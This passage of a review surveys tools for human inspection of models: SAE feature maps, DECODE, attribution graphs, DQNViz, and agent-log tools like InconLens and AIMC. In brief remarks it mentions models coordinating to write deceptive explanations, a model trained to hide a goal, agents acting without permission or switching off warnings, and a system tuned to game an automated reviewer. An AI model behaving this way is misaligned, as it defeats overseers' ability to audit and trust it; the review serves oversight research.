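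Li and colleagues then had 12 computer science students use the system, first to look for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then to explore a subject of their own. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and all 12 students said they would use the system again. Li and colleagues report no score for whether the students found the right feature or understood it correctly, so the study measures satisfaction.

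Another weakness of the map is that it places features by the wording of their explanations, so a feature with a wrong explanation appears in the wrong neighbourhood, where a user searching for the true concept is unlikely to find it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is only as reliable as its underlying SAEs and explanations. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, add that a flat map can separate features that are close neighbours in the original space. They show only features related to a chosen list of concepts and pair the map with a graph of overlapping neighbourhoods. However, they still retrieve those features through automatic explanations, and their evidence consists of examples they picked themselves.

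### The cost of looking at every feature

A single SAE of the size that Li and colleagues used has 16,384 features. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 273 hours, or almost seven 40-hour weeks, to look at each one once. The SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b have 425,984 features, which would take about 7,100 hours, or three and a half working years. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used 30 million features to study one of the company's commercial models. One person would need 500,000 hours to look at them all, or 250 years of full-time work.

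Allowing one minute per judgement is realistic. In a 2026 study, three experts judging features averaged between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement. A more careful labelling of 233 features for the same study took about eight hours, or about two minutes per feature.

Software therefore has to select what a person sees. ConceptViz selects this based on the user's query, which works well when the user knows what to look for but will not reveal a fault that nobody thought to search for.

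### DECODE and the diagnosis of 16,384 features

SAE research now depends on language models both to explain features and to grade those explanations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DECODE* that this is circular, because there is no correct explanation to compare against and nobody has to look at the feature. Their system brings an expert back to judge whether the explanations are sound and, if not, where the fault lies.

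Kim and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b, a larger model in the same family. For each feature, DECODE shows up to 20 passages, drawn equally from four levels of activation so the expert sees both weak and strong responses. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each wrote an explanation of the feature.

Every explanation has three scores between 0 and 1, on which guessing would give 0.5:

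- The *fuzz* score measures whether a language model, given the explanation, can tell passages with the activating words marked from passages with random words marked.
- The *detection* score measures whether it can tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.
- The *embedding* score measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to the activating passages than to the others, and needs no language model as judge.

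DECODE also computes how far the explainers agree. It splits the three explanations into phrases and groups the phrases with similar meanings. A group counts fully if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The idea comes from qualitative research, in which several people code the same interview and compare results. Language models are less independent than human coders because they learn from much the same text, and Kim and colleagues concede that agreement may reflect a shared bias. Llama is one of the explainers and also the judge for the fuzz and detection scores.

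The expert puts each feature into one of five categories, four of which are failures.

| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The explanations match what the passages share | None |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line | SAE |
| Noisy activation | The passages share no coherent pattern | SAE |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Explainers |
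| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainers |

The remedy depends on the source. Better prompts for the explainers cannot fix a feature that has no pattern, and retraining the SAE is wasted effort if only the description is wrong.

In *structural soundness*, one of the work's three stages, the expert compares pairs of features whose columns of *V* point in similar directions. One expert found that feature 13143 responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 responded only to "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the arbitrary division only by reading the two side by side. A tool that grades features one at a time would have missed it.

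In *explanation adequacy*, the expert reads the passages of a single feature, works out what they share and compares that with the explanations. Features with inadequate explanations go on to *failure attribution*, where the expert decides whether the explainers failed to identify a pattern or there was none.

*Active seeding* determines which features the expert sees. It begins with typical examples, 20 in each of the first two stages and 30 in the last. The system uses the expert's labels to train a classifier, a simple program that predicts the label of every other feature. It then recommends cases where the classifier is uncertain and, near the end, cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. The expert then lets the classifier label the rest.

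In the last two stages, this classifier uses 11 numbers per feature, which summarize the scores, the agreement between explainers and the activations. It does not use the text of the passages. An expert may reject an explanation because it misses a word ending, but the classifier can apply that judgement only to features with similar numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when different faults produce the same numbers.

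Three interpretability researchers, P1, P2 and P3, each completed the process in about two hours after a 30-minute tutorial. They made 138, 167 and 168 judgements, many of them about pairs or intermediate stages. Each expert gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, less than 1% of the total. The classifiers labelled the others, with these results:

| Category | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
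| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |

The experts agree on the broad result that about half the features have good explanations and most of the others respond to no coherent pattern, so the main problem lies in the SAE. But the experts disagree widely on the finer categories. P2's session produced 17 times as many cases of missed syntax as P1's.

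To check the labels, Kim and colleagues took the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled them again, and the author chose the final labels. The measure is macro-F1, which combines *precision* and *recall* for each of the five categories and averages the results. Precision is the share of features labelled with a category that belong to it, and recall is the share of features belonging to a category that were labelled with it. A perfect score is 1.

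The experts' sessions scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the 0.36 of fixed rules that use only the automatic measures, but the errors differed. The experts recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while the rules recognized 10% and labeled 58% of them well-explained. The experts also applied a stricter standard, so they recognized 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rules. Mistaking noise for a meaningful feature is probably the worse error for somebody who plans to rely on the features in a safety audit.

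The low totals come mainly from the automatic step. The experts' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while labels from their classifiers scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, and Kim and colleagues recommend such pooling. But the 233 test features are exactly those that at least one expert had inspected, so the combined labels include no automatic ones. Of the net gain in correct labels, 158 came from replacing automatic labels with manual ones and only nine from majority votes. The 0.62 therefore gives no information about labels for the 16,151 features that nobody inspected. The closest available estimate for those is 0.23 to 0.29, which may be too low because active seeding deliberately picks difficult cases.

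Kim and colleagues say the reference answers are not independent either, since they reflect one author's understanding of the categories. Features that respond to several distinct things may also have been labeled as noise because they had no category of their own. DECODE identifies a likely cause, but the paper leaves retraining the SAE and rewriting the prompts out of scope. Unlike E3's repair of a stuck training run, the case study therefore doesn't test whether acting on the diagnosis helps.

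The sessions also showed how a display can influence judgement. P2 read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and P2 looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. Later P2 noticed that the passages expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. P1 and P3 read the passages first and had no such reversals. A comparison of three people is only weak evidence, but Kim and colleagues sensibly recommend that tools show the evidence before the explanations.

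### Attribution graphs that researchers read by hand

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps in between. They train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas the transcoder approximates the output of the layers that process information at each word, using features that are rarely active. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* whose steps people can partly read.

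The researchers draw an *attribution graph* for a given prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible next words. A line from one feature to another has the weight *a* × *w*, where *a* is the source feature's activation and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. Olah and colleagues' attribution formula for the floppy-ear detector has the same form.

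Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines often remain. A researcher then explores the graph in an interactive display, reads the passages that activate each feature, names the features and groups related ones by hand into "supernodes".

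*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph has one path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

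In the rhyming case, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, and when they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word, so this finding deserves more weight than one that confirms what the analyst already believed. They found features for possible rhymes at the line break in about half the poems they examined.

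These interventions are the best tests in the five projects. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. They caution that the intervention method guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph, and they rely most on changes in the model's answer.

They estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they call the rate hard to quantify precisely. A satisfying account is one the researchers found informative, which is a looser standard than a correct one. They describe the published cases as successes and as a biased sample. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the analysis takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words.

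The replacement model is another source of error. On an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, using a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but a matching output can come from a different mechanism. The graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one word to another, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

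Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs on open models, with an interactive viewer on Neuronpedia. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents a program meant to automate the slow step of grouping features by how they respond to varied prompts. It was tested on two circuits about capitals. This automation saves hours of work, but the names then need checking, which is the problem DECODE was built to address.

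### What the cases mean for oversight

These reports show that people can sometimes read a useful fact from a network's internal activity. E3 found a real fault that he had failed to find by other means, and Anthropic's researchers predicted how a commercial language model's answer would change when they altered its features. One good case is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate. Of the five projects, only Anthropic's estimates how often its method works.

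The people in these reports were mostly specialists. E3 was debugging his own classifier, the experts who used DECODE were interpretability researchers, and the creators of attribution graphs read the graphs themselves. The students who tried ConceptViz had all taken part in research on language models. We can't tell from these reports how well a hired rater or an outside auditor would do, and none of the reports compares a human expert with an AI agent using the same display.

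Nearly all the readings also began with something to look for. E3 had a failed training run, the users of LSTMVis and ConceptViz chose a phrase or a concept, and each attribution graph explains one output that a researcher selected. Alignment auditors often lack such a starting point. DECODE comes closest to a general search because it sorts a whole collection of features. But it looks for faults in the features and their explanations, so it could miss a harmful habit in a model whose features are well explained.

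These cases hardly test whether a model could mislead its inspectors. Reading activations gives some protection, because the inspector does not have to accept the model's own account of its reasoning. But language models now write the explanations of those activations, and Kim and colleagues cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which models coordinated to write deceptive explanations. Lindsey and colleagues did trace a model that other researchers had trained to hide a goal, and they found features connected with that goal, but they already knew what it was.

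## Case reports of experts inspecting what a model does

An expert can also study a model from the outside by recording what it does and looking for patterns. This doesn't require naming neurons or features, because the record consists of things people can already read, such as moves in a game, marks on an image or lines of text. But these records are long. One test of a game-playing program contains tens of thousands of moves, and an AI agent can fill many pages of log on a single task. Tools for studying behaviour therefore have to shorten the record, and a reader who never goes back to the original will miss whatever the tools leave out.

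### DQNViz and the restless paddle

*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool for inspecting a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play video games from the screen and the score. The network played Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. Each brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points, with the highest rows worth the most. At every step the network chooses to stay, fire the ball, move left or move right.

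The network learns to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Good estimates satisfy the Bellman equation,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the possible next actions *a*′, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. During play the program takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it makes a small share of its moves at random. Random moves help it discover things it would otherwise never try, but they can also spoil a good move.

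Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019) call this kind of training "blind" in *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application that evidently covers the same tool. In their example, training runs for 200 rounds, each including 25,000 test steps. Developers see summary numbers such as the average reward. They could watch the program play, but that slows training a great deal, and without guidance they would not know which part to watch.

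DQNViz draws each game as a curve. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is the paddle's distance from the right edge, which the tool estimates from the sequence of actions. An earlier design with one coloured dot per action showed the program's actions but not how the paddle moved. On the curve, a paddle that keeps switching direction appears as a dense zigzag, and a paddle that stays put appears as a flat line. Colours also show the actions, because a flat line at the edge can also mean that the program is pushing the paddle against the wall. Clicking on the curve plays the matching clip.

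Because 25,000 steps are a lot to look through even as curves, the tool cuts them into segments of, for example, 100 steps. It compares every pair of segments with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit another, so the same movement still counts as similar when the program performs it more slowly. It then arranges the segments in a tree by similarity. When the analyst selects a branch, the tool highlights that branch's segments on the curves.

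Once the analysts had recognized a pattern, they wrote it as a regular expression, a formula for searching text, so that a computer could count it in every round of training. They wrote the actions as digits (0 for staying, 2 and 3 for moving in the two directions). The pattern they called "hesitating" is (20\*30\*){5,}, which matches a move one way, any number of stays, a move the other way and any number of stays, all repeated at least five times. "Repeating" is 0{30,}, or at least 30 stays in a row. The analysts described successes in the same way, such as "bouncing", in which the ball hits the top two rows at least five times in a row.

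Wang and colleagues attribute one unsuccessful training run to the program hesitating and repeating itself. They noticed that a random move sometimes ended such a loop, but sometimes interrupted an intentional move and made the program lose a life. They therefore wrote an algorithm that uses pattern detection to decide when to make a random move, and compared it with making random moves at two fixed rates, averaging the results over ten runs of 25,000 steps.

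| Choice of random moves | Random moves made | Games played | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 5% | 1,269.4 | 16.6 | 4,198.6 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 492.1 | 9.9 | 3,780.8 |
| Pattern detection | 503.0 | 11.4 | 4,899.2 |

The comparison with the 2% rate is the most informative. Both methods made about 500 random moves, but pattern detection earned 30% more reward, so the timing of the moves mattered as well as their number. In few case reports do analysts do all that they did here, which was to see a pattern, define it precisely enough for a computer to count, change the program in response and measure the result. The experiment shows that the loops were a real fault, but not that the analysts needed the picture to find them, since a programmer who suspected loops could have searched for them directly.

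Breakout is also an unusually easy case. Saldanha (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticizes DQNViz for being specialized to a single environment with few possible actions. Regular expressions can find patterns in Breakout play because each action is recorded as one of four digits, but an agent that writes sentences and code rarely repeats itself so exactly.

### Groups of inputs on which a model fails

Besides loops in time, another kind of pattern is a group of inputs on which a model fails more often than elsewhere, such as the 3s that a digit reader mistakes for 5s. Finding such groups becomes harder when a model produces two outputs and people check only one of them. Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, examine a case of this in biology. They gave electron microscope images of cells to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. The model answered a multiple-choice question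 about the mitochondria in an image, such as how many there were, and in response to a separate request marked each mitochondrion with a point.

A scientist would read the answer, while other software would use the points, for example to outline the mitochondria. If the answer is right and the points are wrong, a scientist who checks only the answer will let bad points through. Mohinta and Cardona call this a *silent failure*. To count such failures they compute

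recall = mitochondria hit by at least one point / all mitochondria in the image,

using outlines from annotated datasets. The points pass if recall is at least 0.5, and a silent failure is a correct answer whose points do not pass.

The dashboard has a grid of question types by datasets. Each cell shows the share of silent failures and the number of images used to calculate it. The supervisor can open individual images from a cell with a high share to see where the points fell, then record a decision to accept the points, send them to an expert, hold them under a stricter threshold or flag the model for revision.

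In a run on 541 image regions, the points failed in 54.4% of the cases with a correct answer, and 27.4% of all cases were silent failures. The points' pass rate was only 5.8 percentage points higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. A supervisor could therefore learn almost nothing about the points by checking the answer. Mohinta and Cardona found a similarly weak link between answers and points in five other versions of the model, which they compared on 753 regions.

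These failures are easier to trust than an analyst's impressions because each one is based on an annotated outline. The pass mark is more arbitrary. Mohinta and Cardona call it permissive and let the supervisor change it. It also ignores stray points, so a model could pass by scattering points all over the image. The dashboard therefore separately reports the share of points that hit a mitochondrion.

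The grid can hide failures that don't follow the five question types and three datasets its designers chose in advance. If the model failed mainly on blurred images, for example, those failures would be spread over many cells and no cell would stand out. The dashboard also requires the correct answers, which someone using the model on new images does not have.

### The log of a single agent

A language model agent works through a task in many steps, so it is hard to tell from a wrong result where the agent went wrong. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws the logs of software-repair agents as a graph. The logs consist of thoughts (the agent's written reasoning), actions (such as editing a file) and results (such as the output of a test). Each line in the graph carries one of twelve labels. When a test fails, for example, the line from that result to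 the agent's next thought is labelled "informative" if the thought uses the failure to plan a repair, and "misinterpretation" if it draws the wrong conclusion.

The reader starts with one node per step, expands the steps into their parts and opens a node to read the original text. A filter can hide everything except, for example, the repetitions. This works well for finding where an agent stopped using its test results, provided somebody has labelled the lines between pairs of nodes. Sajadi and colleagues cite a study in which Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 14,000 such pairs in 120 logs, about 117 per log, and the initial labelling took months. TraceView makes labelling more convenient, but a person still has to read the text at both ends of every line.

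Five researchers tried the tool and filled in a survey. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for whether the tool was more efficient than raw logs, and 4 for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, with a lowest rating of 1 on the second question. Sajadi and colleagues wanted feedback on the design, so the survey did not test whether the participants correctly identified where a repair went wrong.

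### InconLens and repeated runs of the same agent

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a task once and fail the next time. Comparing the attempts could show why. Most tools for inspecting agents show one run at a time. DiLLS, for example, arranges a run's log in levels, from broad activities down to single operations. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *InconLens*, a tool for comparing several runs, after meeting with five developers of agent systems every two weeks for six months.

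The runs are hard to compare because they rarely contain the same steps. One run may get a share price from a website and another may write a program to fetch it. The developers said that they first compare what information each run had obtained at the same stage, and only then how it got there. Yan and colleagues therefore align the runs by *information nodes*, which are milestones such as "found the share price" that a run can reach by any route. InconLens constructs them in four steps:

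1. It extracts the messages of the *orchestrator*, the agent that divides the task and gives instructions to the others. The logs of the other agents contain much more low-level detail, so the tool sets them aside at this stage.
2. It converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of neighbouring messages, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). The value is close to 1 when two messages have similar meanings. Where it drops below a threshold, the tool assumes that the orchestrator has moved on to something new, and starts a new segment.
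3. A language model summarizes each segment in a phrase, and the tool merges phrases with similar meanings. The results are candidate nodes.
4. The developer renames, merges, splits, adds or deletes candidates. The later analysis uses only the nodes that the developer confirms.

A language model then judges whether each run reached each node. It also proposes which nodes depend on which others, and the developer can correct these links.

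A flow diagram shows the runs passing from node to node. A link is green if the runs succeeded, red if they failed, and orange if they failed and then recovered. Its thickness shows how many runs took that path. Yan and colleagues first tried a small, dense symbol for every run at every node, but the experts found the symbols overwhelming. When the developer clicks on a link, another view shows a model-written summary of the errors, groups of similar actions, and each run's sequence of actions in its own row. The last view contains the original logs.

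In the case study, E4, one of the five developers, examined Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent system. It combines an orchestrator with agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The task was to rebalance an investment portfolio, which meant reading the current holdings from files, looking up share prices and an exchange rate, and writing a program that lists the purchases and sales to make.

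None of the five runs finished the task. E4 saw from the nodes that they had failed at different stages, so E4 looked for more than one cause. Some runs failed because the file agent could not find the right path. Others read the files but got stuck looking up prices. According to the error summary, these runs kept sending the web agent to websites without making progress, while some of the more successful runs switched to a program that fetched the data. E4 confirmed this difference in the rows of actions, then opened the logs and found that the websites had eventually blocked the web agent with a reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The orchestrator did not detect that the web agent was stuck.

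E4 suggested that Magentic-One should detect stalled steps, such as repeated visits to the same site, and change its strategy earlier. Wang and colleagues did something similar with the restless paddle, where a program detected a loop and intervened. They measured the effect of their intervention, but Yan and colleagues do not report that anyone built or tested E4's suggestion. The diagnosis is believable because the logs contain the reCAPTCHA. The case is a weaker test of comparing runs because there was no successful run to compare with the failures. E4 had also helped to design the tool.

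In the later interviews, five experts used InconLens to work through the same portfolio case, from the overview down to the logs, in sessions of about 70 minutes. They rated mental demand at 2.8 and frustration at 2.2 on a seven-point scale, where lower is better. One said that the tool replaced hours of comparing logs line by line. Yan and colleagues conclude that InconLens supports "more systematic and accurate diagnosis", but they did not measure accuracy or time, and nobody worked on the case with raw logs alone. The interviews show that experienced developers liked this way of working and could follow it after a short introduction.

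### AI Scientist Mission Control and a collection of 103 papers

InconLens compares a handful of attempts at one task, but an agent that runs continuously produces more work than anyone has time to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* tackles this problem for the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which comes up with research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. FARS started on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, roughly one every two and a half hours. AIMC's two creators analysed the first 103, together with reviews and scores from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer.

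They first looked at the distribution of scores and found that 75.7% of the papers scored between 5 and 6, which AIMC labels "acceptable", and very few scored higher. To find out what was wrong with the weaker ones, they used an OpenAI model to extract the criticisms from the reviews, then checked and standardized the categories by hand. A network diagram shows which criticisms tend to occur together. A bar chart shows that weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and thin statistics were more common in papers that scored below 5 than in the rest.

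Other views show the papers in the order FARS produced them. Complaints about missing methodological detail became less common over time, while complaints that a method had been tried on only one task or dataset became more common. In a projection of the papers by content, later papers increasingly filled the empty areas, though the creators had expected them to form tighter clusters. The creators warn that the layout depends on the projection's settings, as it does in an activation atlas.

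The view for choosing what to read plots every paper by novelty and impact. A paper's novelty is the average of 1/*f* over its keywords, where *f* is how often a keyword occurs in the collection. A paper whose three keywords occur once, twice and four times gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Impact is the score from the automated reviewer. Lines at the two medians divide the plot into four areas, and AIMC recommends the papers high on both measures for expert review.

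The numbers measure less than their labels suggest. A paper on a well-worn subject counts as novel if FARS wrote about that subject only once, because the formula doesn't account for research outside the collection. "Impact" is an automated opinion of a paper that may have had no readers. The finding about weaknesses is partly circular because the same reviewer wrote the criticisms and gave the scores, so a link between them may show only that the reviewer was consistent.

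The AIMC paper acknowledges much of this. It warns that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound, and says that domain experts have not yet evaluated the system, so all the findings so far come from the people who built it. Specialists could fairly easily test the recommendations by reading twenty papers that AIMC recommends and twenty chosen at random, without knowing which were which, and judging whether the recommended ones are better.

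Such a check matters more if developers act on the scores. The creators hope the views will eventually guide improvements to systems like FARS. A research system tuned to score well with an automated reviewer would learn to avoid the faults that reviewer detects, but might keep the others.

### Which methods suit long agent logs

The tools follow a similar routine of summarizing the record, lining up parts of it for the reader to compare, and pointing to evidence that deserves a closer look. With agent logs, lining up the parts is the hardest step. A fixed formula can do it for Breakout because every step is one of four actions. Agents write free text and reach the same result by different routes, so someone has to decide which passages correspond. TraceView leaves this to a person, which is slow. InconLens has a language model propose matches that a developer corrects, which seems more practical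 for long logs.

Comparing runs works best on a repeatable task with clear milestones. Yan and colleagues say that on open-ended tasks the runs may differ so much that broad nodes hide important details and narrow nodes have no counterpart in the other runs. The nodes are also meant to capture what recurs across runs, but an alignment auditor may be looking for something an agent did only once. If an agent deleted a file without permission in one run out of a hundred, that step would probably not become a milestone.

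These tools should make more use of simple searches. A program can count how often an agent opened the same web page in a row without using a language model. It can check every log in full, and the agent's explanations don't affect the count. But a rule catches only what somebody has thought of, so simple searches can only supplement open-ended reading.

Auditors need a way back to the original log more than any other feature. In the portfolio case, the error summary described the symptom, an agent stuck in a loop on websites, but E4 found the cause only by reading the log.

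### Summaries written by another model

Yan and colleagues admit that the language model behind InconLens may hallucinate, and their main safeguard is letting users trace a summary back to the log. They also suggest having the model judge each node several times and taking a vote. Voting would remove occasional errors, but not those the model makes every time. They report no error rate for the model's judgements, so it is hard to know how much either measure helps.

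Links to the log protect readers against false statements much better than against omissions. If a summary wrongly reports that a run failed to read a file, the reader can open the linked passage and see the mistake. If the summary leaves out that the agent switched off a warning, the reader has no link to follow and could discover the omission only by reading parts of the log that the summary gave no reason to open. An auditor who relies on such tools should therefore also read some randomly chosen parts of the raw log, preferably before seeing the summary, as the DECODE sessions suggested.

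The agent under inspection also wrote much of the material used to inspect it. InconLens builds its milestones from the orchestrator's text, and if the orchestrator wrongly treats a step as finished, its text will describe the step that way. The later check against the execution record may catch this, but a language model does that check too. AIMC has even more such layers, since one system wrote the papers, another reviewed them and a third extracted the criticisms.

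Mohinta and Cardona's figures show that a readable output can be a poor guide to the rest of what a model does. More than half of their model's correct answers came with points that failed, although nothing in the training they describe rewarded the model for hiding bad points. The model gave its answer and its points in response to separate requests, so the answer was not meant as a report on the points.

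## What surveys of the literature found about its evidence

The case reports in the last two sections offer very different kinds of evidence. E3's repair of a stuck training run ended in a working model, while students rated ConceptViz highly but nobody scored their answers. Learning which kind is typical requires reading many papers and recording the same facts about each, which several groups have done. They largely agree on what the papers contain but disagree sharply about what it proves.

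### What 52 papers reported

Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined whether the claims in VIS4ML papers match the evidence behind them. They started with 414 papers, 259 from Yuan and colleagues' survey and 155 newer ones from a keyword search. They kept a paper only if it presented an interactive visualization for analysing machine learning, explained how a person could use it to change something, stated its design goals and included some evaluation. Of the 76 papers that qualified, they sampled 52, and each took two to three hours to read and code. The sample includes CNNVis, LSTMVis, DQNViz and ActiVis.

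For each insight in a paper, Subramonyam and Hullman recorded what the user learned, what the user needed to know beforehand and whether anyone acted on the insight. They distinguished actions someone took, such as correcting labels and retraining the model, from actions someone only suggested.

| What the paper contains | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case report | 52 |
| An action, either taken or suggested | 42 |
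| An action that somebody took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of how well users performed | 8 |

All 52 papers used case reports as evidence, some of them about imaginary users. In 27 papers, the reports included an action that someone actually took, but in 12 of these only the authors acted, in demonstrations they had designed themselves. Nineteen papers described an effect on a model, and most of these gave a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 contain no concrete evidence that using the tool made a model better or worse. Asking users for their opinions was much more common, and 34 papers did so.

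The last two rows of the table measure different things. A model may improve after an expert uses a tool even if the expert would have found the same fix without it. A test of user performance can separate the tool's contribution from the expert's, for instance by timing people on a set task with and without the tool. Only eight papers measured user performance, and not all of them made such a comparison.

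These counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, because it prints 42 of 52 as 82.7% instead of 80.8%. Subramonyam and Hullman also say that E3's repair lowered the model's error by 9%, but about 9% was the error that remained. Neither mistake affects the main result, but they show that a survey can make a case sound stronger than it was, even when its writers are sceptical.

### The same experts and the same datasets

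In 40 of the 52 papers, the researchers consulted experts while designing the tool. This is good practice, but in several papers the same experts then evaluated the result, and in three the authors themselves served as experts. Experts who requested a tool's features know where to find them and probably want the project to succeed. Their evaluation can show that the tool suits the people who helped design it, but it is a poor guide to how well outsiders could use it, and alignment auditors are often outsiders.

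The datasets were familiar too. Nine papers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Seven used CIFAR-10 and six used the handwritten digits of MNIST. A well-known dataset helps researchers check a tool, because a tool that misses a known pattern must be faulty. But researchers who already know the pattern can keep adjusting the tool until the pattern appears. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), Subramonyam calls the resulting measure of usefulness "quite narrow".

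Hardly any of the papers stated what users need to know. Subramonyam and Hullman inferred it from the design goals and found that 14 papers relied on knowledge of the data, 11 on knowledge of machine learning and 10 on skill in diagnosing models. One paper described a domain expert unfamiliar with complex modelling, yet its tool required users to interpret a model's weights and residuals (the gaps between predicted and actual values). Without knowing which skills a tool requires, nobody can predict whether a hired rater or a new auditor could use it.

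Unstated skills matter most when a display can mislead. Sixteen papers used t-SNE, a projection method that can show clusters where the data have none unless someone tunes it carefully. In one tool, an expert looks for wrong labels by searching a map of clothing photographs for dots of the wrong colour. Hullman warned in the Stanford article that such maps show real clusters well but can also suggest structure that doesn't exist. An expert can check a suspicious label by looking at the photograph, but only a couple of the 52 papers tested whether a broader insight held up under other conditions, and the proof was usually the expert's own judgement.

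### How easily a weak tool produces a success story

Most papers present one to three cases in which the tool seems to help. Subramonyam and Hullman compare such a case to an existence proof, which shows that something can happen. Showing that a tool helps on average would require many more cases and a comparison with what experts do without it.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a tool helps in only 10% of the scenarios in which people might use it, and its authors try 20 scenarios. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance of at least one success story is therefore

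1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or about 88%. The authors could report that success honestly, and a reader would have no idea that the tool usually fails.

Further success stories help distinguish a good tool from a weak one, but only modestly. On the same assumptions, this weak tool produces at least two successes 61% of the time and at least three 32% of the time. A tool that helps in half of all scenarios would almost certainly produce at least three, so three stories are about three times as likely from the good tool as from the weak one. A single story barely distinguishes them. Readers would learn far more from the number of attempts, since two successes in 20 tries suggest a much weaker tool than ten in 20.

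Papers rarely report how many analyses their authors tried before choosing which to present. Subramonyam and Hullman found one exception, the LSTMVis paper, which reports that many were explored. Even that paper doesn't make clear whether finding good examples required a wide search or there were many to choose from.

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that authors report seven things:

1. All the datasets they used in examples and evaluations.
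2. All limits on scale and memory.
3. How long users need to learn the system, including how long the experts in the case studies took.
4. Where users became confused or failed.
5. Statistics on the model, the pipeline and its deployment before and after any change that the tool inspired.
6. The settings of any processing step, and how they arrived at them.
7. How much time and effort they spent finding the insights they present.

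The seventh item addresses the problem in the illustration, and the fourth would expose many of the failures. But all seven concern documentation, so a paper could follow all of them and still not compare the tool with a simpler way of working. Subramonyam and Hullman call their recommendations tentative, since nobody has tested whether they improve research.

### Why these tools are hard to evaluate

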